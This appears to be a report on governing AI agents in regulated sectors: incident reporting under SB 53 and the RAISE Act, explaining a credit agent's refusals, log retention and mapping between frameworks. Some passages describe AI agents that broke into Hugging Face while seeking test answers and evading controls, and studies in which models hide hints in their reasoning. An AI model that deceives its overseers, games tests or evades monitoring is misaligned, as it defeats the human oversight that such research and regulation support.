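The scope of a review limits what it can show, too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so the review could offer little evidence of how well OpenAI's staff responded to warnings.

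### Reporting incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, gives the main deadlines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
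| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue over $500 million |

California has a shorter deadline of 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Its reporting duty covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, even if their revenue is below $500 million.

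It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that the agents' conduct fits this category. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for test answers and that evading controls is not always deception.

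If the law did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. A 72-hour limit would have made it due on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either deadline. But neither limit would have shortened the 23 days between the alert on 27 June and the discovery. If a company is slow to investigate warnings, its reporting period may also start late.

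Most organisations that use agents fall outside both laws because they do not train frontier models. The lender buys its agent, and the software company builds on another developer's model. Reportable harm also has to be far more serious than the harm most failures of business agents cause. An agent could wrongly refuse 10,000 loans or delete a company's database without either law requiring a report.

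Organisations that deploy agents can face much shorter deadlines than either state law sets for frontier developers. Under DORA, an EU bank must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an IT incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These deadlines would apply if a faulty agent caused the incident.

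## Explaining what an agent did

An organisation can detect a faulty decision and report it on time but still be unable to explain it to the person affected. This is partly because the rules use "explanation" to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of explanation

| Meaning | Question about the credit agent | Who can demand it | What an agent trace supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General account | How does the agent assess applications? | Authorities and the lender, under the AI Act; applicants, under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR | Very little |
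| Individual reasons | Why did this applicant get a refusal? | The applicant, under Regulation B in the US and under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act in the EU | The facts and figures used, but not always the reason |
| Reconstruction | Which actions led to the refusal letter? | Mainly authorities investigating a fault; the applicant has no separate right to it | Nearly everything, if the trace is complete |

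The general account belongs in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the AI Act's duty to make outputs interpretable for deployers from the explanation that deployers owe to the people affected. The two are connected, because a lender that can't interpret its agent's output can explain little to an applicant.

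Giving a person reasons for a decision takes less detail than reconstructing what the agent did, but still takes some. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) states that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and how. An applicant should therefore be able to learn that the agent took the income figure from payslips and not from the form.

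### Why feature scores reveal little about a run

For static models, a common way to find individual reasons is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the result. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players:

φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S ranges over every set of inputs without input i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. φ(i) is the average change in the expected output when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

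For a simple sum with independent inputs, the formula reduces to comparing each input with its average. Suppose a lender applied SHAP to the affordability calculation in the refusal described earlier, with averages invented for this example. The margin is the money left each month after the new loan repayment.

| Input | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
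| Income | €2,600 | €2,150 | −€450 |
| Expenses | €1,500 | €1,480 | +€20 |
| Existing debt repayments | €250 | €310 | −€60 |
| New loan repayment | €350 | €400 | −€50 |
| Margin | €500 | −€40 | −€540 |

SHAP correctly attributes most of the shortfall to income, but the income figure is wrong because the sub-agent missed an unreadable payslip. With the correct figure of €2,250 instead of €2,150, the margin would have been €60. SHAP doesn't check its inputs, so it can't identify the misreading that caused the refusal.

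Using the agent's five steps as the inputs instead would fail. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP needs a value for every combination of inputs, but when components depend on one another, most combinations are undefined or certain to fail. The credit agent's five steps have 32 combinations, and only the complete one produces a properly calculated refusal. If that combination counts as 1 and all the others as 0, the formula gives each step exactly one fifth of the total, and the result is the same for every refusal.

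Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings experimentally in *From Features to Actions*. They first trained static models to recognise IT job advertisements and measured how much the ranking of influential words changed when they altered the text slightly. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, a simple logistic regression scored 0.86 and a neural network 0.61. Attribution can be fairly stable for a static model, though less so for a more complex one.

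They then examined an agent's traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model labelled each trace for six kinds of fault. The agent had lost track of the state of its task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers applied SHAP to these labels to rank the faults by how strongly they predicted failure overall, but they needed the traces to establish what had gone wrong in a particular run.

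The result is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The language model's labels may be wrong, and the published percentages match 19 failures and 31 successes, not the 22 and 28 that the paper reports. In a second set of 33 web tasks, the agent succeeded only twice, which is too few successes to compare with the failures.

### Storing the model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and storing this text costs little. The text may leave out what actually influenced the answer, even though it often reads like the explanation an applicant wants.

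Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their experiments. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions and added a hint that pointed to one answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

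Reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a lender can't treat length as a sign of candour. In a related experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the basic test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier score. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Two ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates of 70% and 83%, so no single percentage is a reliable measure of a model's honesty. However, none of the models acknowledged every hint.

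In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A lender that stored only the final answers would therefore lose most of these disclosures.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions as well.

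*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant follow-up for agents. It tested whether it matters where a model finds the information that influences it. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the model also receives material that reveals the user's politics. The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in a tool call's result, and checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

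All 15 open-weight models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. There was a related gap in how often the models silently followed the preference. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed this second gap for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

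These tasks concerned opinions rather than loan files, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves. But the credit agent receives the sub-agent's findings in much the same way, so the lender should be especially wary of treating the credit agent's reasoning as evidence of how it used those findings.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence from tests of 11 models, including recent ones. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but most seldom did so when a hint required real calculation. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about difficult work. But an irrelevant detail, such as an applicant's job title, could influence whether the agent counts a bonus as regular income, and this would require no difficult calculation.

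*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for overseeing AI systems.

Even faithful reasoning would not have revealed the payslip error. The main agent could truthfully write that an income of €2,150 left too little for the loan, without knowing that the figure was wrong. A lender can reasonably store the reasoning as a lead for investigators, with the same privacy protections as the rest of the trace, but should check it against other evidence before copying it into a refusal letter.

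### Reasons from rules and recorded facts

A safer approach is to have an ordinary program write the reasons from the recorded calculation. For this refusal, the letter could read: "We calculated your monthly income as €2,150, using two payslips. After expenses of €1,480 and debt repayments of €310, you would have €360 left, which is less than the loan repayment of €400."

This explanation is reliable only if the rule determines the outcome. If the agent could also refuse someone who passed the affordability test, the program might give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. The host program should therefore apply the cut-off itself and prevent the agent from overriding it.

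The recorded facts can still be wrong, but stating them gives the applicant a chance to notice. Someone who submitted three payslips will see that the lender used only two. Showing the applicant these figures before deciding would be better still, though it would delay the decision.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write, test and update the rules, and the lender loses some of the flexibility it bought the agent for. A rule might count a bonus as regular income only if it appears on all three payslips. Such a rule is easy to explain but unfair to someone who receives a reliable bonus every December. Young notes a similar limit in research that has models translate questions into program code. The resulting explanation matches the calculation by design, but the method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code.

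Chaduvula and colleagues recommend keeping an explanation together with its evidence and checks on its reliability. The lender could do this by storing the letter with the relevant trace entries, the host program's record of which payslips were opened, and the result of a rerun.

### Rerunning the case with one change

The Court of Justice suggested telling people what would have changed the result. A lender that uses a fixed affordability rule can simply calculate that €40 more income would have been enough. If a language model's judgement affects the result, the lender has to rerun the agent several times to find out what would have changed it.

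*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of experiment. The system finds an unexpected behaviour, makes 5 to 15 separate edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30.

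The lender could run the disputed application 30 times with the original files and 30 times with a readable copy of the third payslip. If refusals fell from 30 to none, the unreadable file caused the refusals. If the agent refused the application in only 17 of the 30 runs with the original files, chance had affected the decision, and the lender would struggle to defend the refusal.

A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 in model use. At that price, a lender that refused 600 applications a day would pay $600 to $1,200 a day to investigate them all, but very little if it investigated only complaints. Investigating full agent runs could cost more, because most of the experiments used ordinary chat prompts. The lender would also need a closed environment, so that a rerun doesn't query the credit bureau again or send another letter.

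Choosing a fair change is hard. If the lender raises the income on the application form but not on the payslips, the agent may refuse because the figures no longer match. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments that changed several things at once, and cases where trivial rewording altered the result for no apparent reason. They also warn that many of their system's explanations were probably partly wrong, though often compelling. The lender should therefore report the measured effect of a change and be cautious about any model-generated explanation for it.

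Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors three tools for examining a model's internal activity, but none improved their predictions of which edits would change the model's behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone.

### Letting the agent prepare the decision

The lender could also use the agent only to collect and organise information, and leave the decision to a simple scorecard or an employee. A scorecard is cheap to run and makes the reasons for a decision easy to calculate, but the lender has to build and validate it, and it can't account for circumstances its designers left out.

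An employee can consider such circumstances, but at a much higher cost. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 daily applications would take about 167 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 600 proposed refusals would take 50 hours, but would miss any loans that the agent had wrongly recommended approving.

Neither arrangement removes errors in the preparation. A scorecard that receives an incorrect income of €2,150 will process it correctly and still produce the wrong result. The recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues examine with a bank's software and compliance staff has the same weakness. It extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist before a person makes the final decision. If a parsing error keeps a good candidate off the shortlist, the recruiter may never see their CV.

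The lender's employee should therefore see the payslips and any warnings from the sub-agent, as well as the agent's summary. Zhu and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which human overseers take the blame for a system's mistakes. An employee who has only seconds to approve a refusal is in that position. If employees almost always follow the agent's recommendation, the recommendation may count as the automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, in which case the lender would have to explain it.

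## One agent under several frameworks at once

The credit agent refused application 4477 in 21 seconds, and six of the frameworks described so far apply, or could apply, to what it did in that time. In the table, "specific" means that a framework describes a duty in enough detail for an outsider to notice what is missing, and "general" means that it leaves most of the content to the organisation.

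| Duty | AI Act | GDPR | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI framework | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Binding, specific: events for three purposes, kept at least six months | Binding, general: evidence of compliance | Certifiable, general: logs of relevant events | Certifiable, general: event logs while the system is in use | Voluntary, general: documentation, not logs | Voluntary, specific: user exchanges, tool calls and reasoning |
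| Access control | Binding, general: resistance to outside attack | Binding, general: appropriate security | Certifiable, specific: grant, review, change and remove rights | Certifiable, general: access to the organisation's own documents | Voluntary, general: evaluate security | Voluntary, specific: a separate identity with narrow, temporary permissions |
| Continuous monitoring | Binding, specific: the deployer monitors use, the provider monitors after sale | Binding, general: review the impact assessment if the risk changes | Certifiable, general: unusual behaviour in networks and systems | Certifiable, general: performance | Voluntary, general: behaviour in production | Voluntary, specific: alerts with set responses, and override rates |
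| Explanation | Binding, specific: the system's role and the decision's main elements | Binding, specific: the procedure and principles actually applied | None | Certifiable, general: information for users and other interested parties | Voluntary, general: interpret output in context | Voluntary, general: say what the agent may do and whom to contact |

The duties in the AI Act column start for credit agents in December 2027, so for now the lender must meet only those in the GDPR column. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a broad pause.

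Access control has the biggest mismatch between how binding the texts are and how detailed they are. The two binding laws contain little about an agent's permissions, while Singapore's framework, which no European lender has to follow, covers them in the most detail. The lender could sensibly use that framework to work out how to comply with the two laws.

### One record, several duties

The lender can reuse a well-designed log entry for many of these duties. For example, each part of the entry for the bureau query at 10:14:05 serves a different purpose.

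| Part of the entry | Content | Duties it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Time, type of event and outcome | 10:14:05 UTC; bureau query; report returned | Logging under the AI Act and both ISO standards |
| Agent, and the person who gave it authority | Credit agent; head of consumer lending | Access control under ISO/IEC 27001 and Singapore's framework |
| Application and report numbers | 4477; 2101 | Evidence under the GDPR; the explanation to the applicant |
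| Versions of the model and tools | As run on that day | Monitoring after sale; detecting a substantial modification |
| Run number | Shared with the affordability calculation and the letter | Traceability under the AI Act; the explanation to the applicant |

An entry with only the first two rows would probably satisfy a security auditor, but the lender couldn't use it to answer the applicant. Adding the other three takes little work when designing the log, but nobody can reliably add them a year later.

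Even the full entry is only evidence, and the lender still needs an employee who can stop the agent. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a structured record can support human oversight and monitoring but does not itself fulfill those duties. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it. The lender can use the same entries for several duties, but it has to join them into a trace first.

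### The same word for different duties

Security monitoring covers intruders and misuse, while AI monitoring covers bad outcomes. Suppose the agent normally refuses 600 of 2,000 applications a day, but refuses 900 after a model update. Every query has a valid token and every account behaves normally, so nothing triggers a security alert. An outcome monitor should raise an alert the same day. If an intruder instead copies 50 payslips from the archive, the refusal rate stays at 30%, and only the security monitor can detect the copying.

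Both monitors can use the same log, but they need different thresholds and different people to respond. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a study of AI in transport systems, merges two requirements only if both call for the same action on the same thing. Checking the quality of a dataset and checking a model for bias both involve the dataset, but the actions differ, so the study keeps two controls and uses one report for both. By that test, the lender needs two monitoring controls and one log.

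"Explanation" is just as ambiguous. If analysts discover that the update caused the 300 extra refusals, they have explained a change in the system, but each applicant is still entitled to individual reasons, such as having only €360 left over to cover a €400 repayment. NIST's outcome on explaining the model, Measure 2.9, doesn't cover individual reasons either. The ISO/IEC 42001 mapping that NIST publishes links it to data provenance, deployment, technical documentation and information for users, none of which gives an applicant a reason.

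Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that the AI Act assigns risk by listing uses, while NIST's framework measures it in context. The credit agent could therefore be high-risk in law even if the lender's own tests found little risk, and a lender that relied on those tests alone could wrongly drop a legal duty altogether. Dhiman recommends recording the two results separately, which seems right, because an average of them would have no legal meaning.

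### Minimum retention and deletion

The rules on retention look contradictory when set side by side. Some apply only to particular businesses or countries.

| Rule | Material | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | At least six months, and long enough for the system's purpose |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
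| GDPR, Article 5 | Personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Regulation B, US | Credit application, notice and information used | 25 months after the notice |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Records of covered decisions | Three years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, US | Brokers' business communications | At least three years |
| PCI DSS | Logs of access to card data | At least 12 months |
| ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and Singapore frameworks | Logs | The organisation decides |

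The ten-year rule creates little conflict with the GDPR because technical documentation need not contain any applicant's data. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs does conflict with it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents for illegal behaviour, reproduces the GDPR's rule that an organisation may keep data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes.

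Suppose the agent refuses an applicant on 6 December 2027, and national law gives the applicant three years to sue. The AI Act's six months end on 6 June 2028, and the time to sue ends on 6 December 2030. What the lender should do with a request for deletion depends on when it arrives:

- **February 2028:** the lender can normally refuse to delete the required log entries, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that the law requires an organisation to keep. The exception does not cover a payslip's note on sick leave if the log never needed it.
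- **December 2028:** the six months are over. The lender can still keep what it needs to defend itself against a claim, under another exception, but it has to be able to say why it needs each item.
- **January 2031:** the applicant can no longer sue. Unless another law requires storage, the lender should delete the trace, and should have done so without being asked.

The first answer is less certain than it looks, because the AI Act lets data protection law set a different period for logs. Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act: Mapping the Interplays with the GDPR* (2026) finds overlap, tension and inconsistency between the two laws. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, said they would issue joint guidelines with the Commission later that year. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

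Longer retention also exposes more people. At 2,000 applications a day, six months of traces cover about 365,000 applications, and three years cover 2.19 million. If the lender kept full traces of refusals for three years but of approvals for only six months, it would hold traces of about 912,500 applications, 58% fewer than if it kept them all for three years. It should keep the affordability calculation for approved loans longer than six months, since a borrower who cannot repay may argue that the lender should have refused.

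To delete one person's data while keeping a tamper-evident log intact, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the entries and destroys their keys. It derives each entry's key from a master key for a whole period, so the master key must be destroyed too, or anyone who has it can recompute the deleted key. If one master key covered a day, destroying it to erase one applicant would also make the other 1,999 applications unreadable, so the lender would do better to use a separate master key for each application. According to the paper, whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still identify someone.

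### Full traces and minimisation

As Kaptein and colleagues describe the conflict, the log contains the data it is meant to protect. Khan and K S avoid this conflict with a record they built for coding sessions, which leaves out the content and took up 20% of the space of the raw logs.

The lender can't go that far, because it must be able to explain a refusal, but it doesn't need to record everything either. If each of the three payslips has 40 entries, the agent reads 120 but uses only the three monthly pay figures. The trace can hold those figures, the other amounts in the calculation and a note of any file that failed to open. The payslips stay in the separate archive.

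### Logs that the provider holds

The sub-agent's log is the most likely to be lost, because it is stored on the software company's servers. The company may delete it after six months if that period suits the agent's purpose, while the lender keeps its own log for three years. If the sub-agent's log has been deleted and the applicant complains in month nine, the lender can show that the sub-agent reported an income of €2,150, but nobody can show that one payslip failed to open. Both companies could have kept their logs for the minimum period and still be unable to explain the refusal.

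Even if a log exists, it can reach the lender too late. The GDPR normally gives the lender a month to answer an access request. If the software company takes three weeks to send the sub-agent's entries, the lender has little more than a week to understand them and write to the applicant.

Butt and colleagues separate four things that companies often conflate: where the AI runs, where the evidence originates, who can change the system and who has the legal duty. When the evidence originates at one company and the duty lies with another, they give the first a duty to produce the evidence and the second a duty to accept it, and link the two duties by contract. For the credit agent, the contract could require the software company to send the lender the sub-agent's entries within an hour of each run, so that the lender controls its own copy.

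The contract also needs a clause on who keeps the logs after it ends. If the software company handles applicants' data on the lender's behalf, the GDPR requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. The AI Act may be such a law. If the lender left on 31 March 2028, the company would have to keep any of that day's logs still under its control until at least 30 September. Without such a clause, one company might assume that the other had kept the only copy.

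### Changing one fact

Small changes in what an agent does can alter the legal duties that apply to it more than replacing its model would. Nannini and colleagues therefore link specific actions to the laws they trigger, including the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. The next table shows which binding duties remain when one fact about the credit agent changes.

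| Duty | EU consumer loan | Internal coding agent | US lender, not a bank | Loan for a holiday in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | AI Act and GDPR | GDPR, for personal data | Regulation B and the Safeguards Rule | GDPR |
| Access control | AI Act and GDPR | GDPR, for personal data | Safeguards Rule | GDPR |
| Continuous monitoring | AI Act and GDPR | GDPR, for personal data | Security only, under the Safeguards Rule | GDPR |
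| Explanation | GDPR, or the AI Act where the GDPR gives no such right | Normally none | Regulation B | GDPR and national consumer credit law |

If the lender uses an agent only to write its own software, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply, and neither does the duty to explain, because the agent makes no decision about anyone. Security becomes the main concern. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, 208 records contained a string that was almost certainly an access token, although there were only five different tokens. A company whose ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers software development would have to apply its usual controls to the agent.

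The logs may also be harder to collect when an agent runs on someone's own computer. *Right to History* (2026) argues that the AI Act's logging article assumes a central provider, whereas such an agent may have no provider in control of the log. A company whose developers run agents on their laptops should collect the logs centrally. But if it then used an AI system to rate the developers from those logs, the rating system would be high-risk, because the AI Act lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use.

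If the lender and all its applicants are in the United States, the AI Act does not apply, and normally neither does the GDPR. The lender must still give reasons for refusals, and this duty is in some ways stricter because Regulation B requires the specific principal reasons for every refusal, whether a person or an agent decided. Lenders that are not banks must also follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires them to limit access to customer information and log what authorised users do.

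Federal law imposes no equivalent of the AI Act's monitoring duty, and the bank supervisors' guidance on models excludes agents. The lender would still be unwise to stop monitoring outcomes, because lending discrimination is illegal whether or not the lender monitors for it. State law may add duties.

If the agent decided only on loans for holidays, which the Commission's draft guidelines leave out of the high-risk category, the AI Act would no longer require the lender to keep logs for at least six months or monitor the system, and the applicant would lose the right to an explanation under Article 86. The applicant would notice little difference, because the GDPR would still give them access to the logic of a fully automated refusal. The lender would need nearly the same trace to provide it.

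Fewer of the duties apply to trading agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that algorithmic trading is not on the AI Act's list, so the logging duty may not apply to a trading agent directly, and that US rules for brokers cover the firm's books but not the agent's internal trace. Neither the Act nor the US rules settle whether the firm must keep prompts, changes to the agent's memory or its reasoning. When a firm trades on its own account, there is also no rejected applicant who could demand reasons.

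### Who makes the mappings between frameworks

Companies that work under several frameworks often buy or download a mapping, or crosswalk, that lists which clauses in one framework correspond to those in another. Its authority depends on who made it and how.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings that users of its AI framework have submitted. Microsoft supplied the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's staff check submissions against a few conditions, such as whether they describe NIST's framework accurately, but a listing does not mean that NIST endorses a mapping or that the mapping has full coverage. Two mappings link NIST's documents to AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework, but none links them to Singapore's framework for agents.

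Microsoft's mapping is a reasonable index of related items but weak evidence that they match. It uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published text, and gives two different titles each for items B.2.2 and B.3.2. It links NIST's outcome on monitoring in production, Measure 2.4, to ISO's items on monitoring and event logs, without indicating how close the match is. A lender that met the NIST outcome without storing any logs could fail an audit under the ISO standard.

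The method used to map one framework to another can change the result completely. INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, mapped NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. The version NIST (2025) publishes links the whole Govern function to clauses on leadership, roles, resources and evaluation. TheArtOfService's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a vendor's computed mapping of the same two documents, matches one of NIST's 72 items and reports 1% coverage.

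Coverage can differ depending on the direction of the comparison, because one broad item may match several narrow ones. But the vendor's reverse comparison, which reports 33% coverage, is inconsistent. Its headline lists 32 mapped controls and one gap, while its text lists 11 mapped controls and 22 gaps. A buyer should not take either percentage as a measure of compliance.

Researchers explain the methods behind their mappings better, but most of these mappings have had little outside checking. One person made and reviewed the mappings in *AppSec Core* (2026), which covers software security, and nobody has measured whether a second expert would agree. Earlier versions reported that links based on similarity agreed with outside references 100% and 97.46% of the time. The 2026 paper corrects those figures and finds that hand-chosen links agree far better than those based on similarity.

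In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model proposes links and a fixed program accepts or rejects them. The tests used an invented energy company, artificial evidence and gaps the researchers had planted. Buscemi and colleagues applied their AI Act checks to a real automotive system. They present the mapping as a reference that others may adapt, not as a definitive reading of the law.

Butt and colleagues used software to confirm that every link in the mapping has a target and to compare four example deployments. The results were stable where AI ran in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud, and shrank predictably where one of these parts was missing. The software could not confirm that the links are correct, which would take independent experts, audits by practitioners or use in a working organisation. Butt and colleagues list all three as still to be done. None of these works reports a test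 of whether a control mapped from one framework satisfied an auditor or regulator under another.

Even if the clauses of two standards matched perfectly, meeting one wouldn't have the legal effect of meeting the other. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the EU's draft quality management standard, has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A software company with an ISO certificate could use the annex to find documents it already has, but not as a substitute for the EU standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the ISO standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

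### What combining the work saves

The available figure for savings comes from Butt and colleagues, who reduced 154 requirements from the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework to 12 controls with 20 supporting documents. Sixteen of the documents serve all three frameworks. In their full deployments, this cut the number of documents by 45.9%, from 37 to 20. In partial deployments, it cut the number by 25% to 50%.

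Their software calculated the saving by comparing the combined set with a list of the documents that three separate programmes would produce. The saving is in documents, not hours, and a document that has to satisfy three readers may take longer to write and review. The figure also leaves out the GDPR and ISO/IEC 27001, so it would not apply directly to the credit agent. Dhiman works through a credit-scoring example and expects one set of evaluations, decision logs and assessments to serve the same three frameworks. He leaves measuring the saving on real systems to future work.
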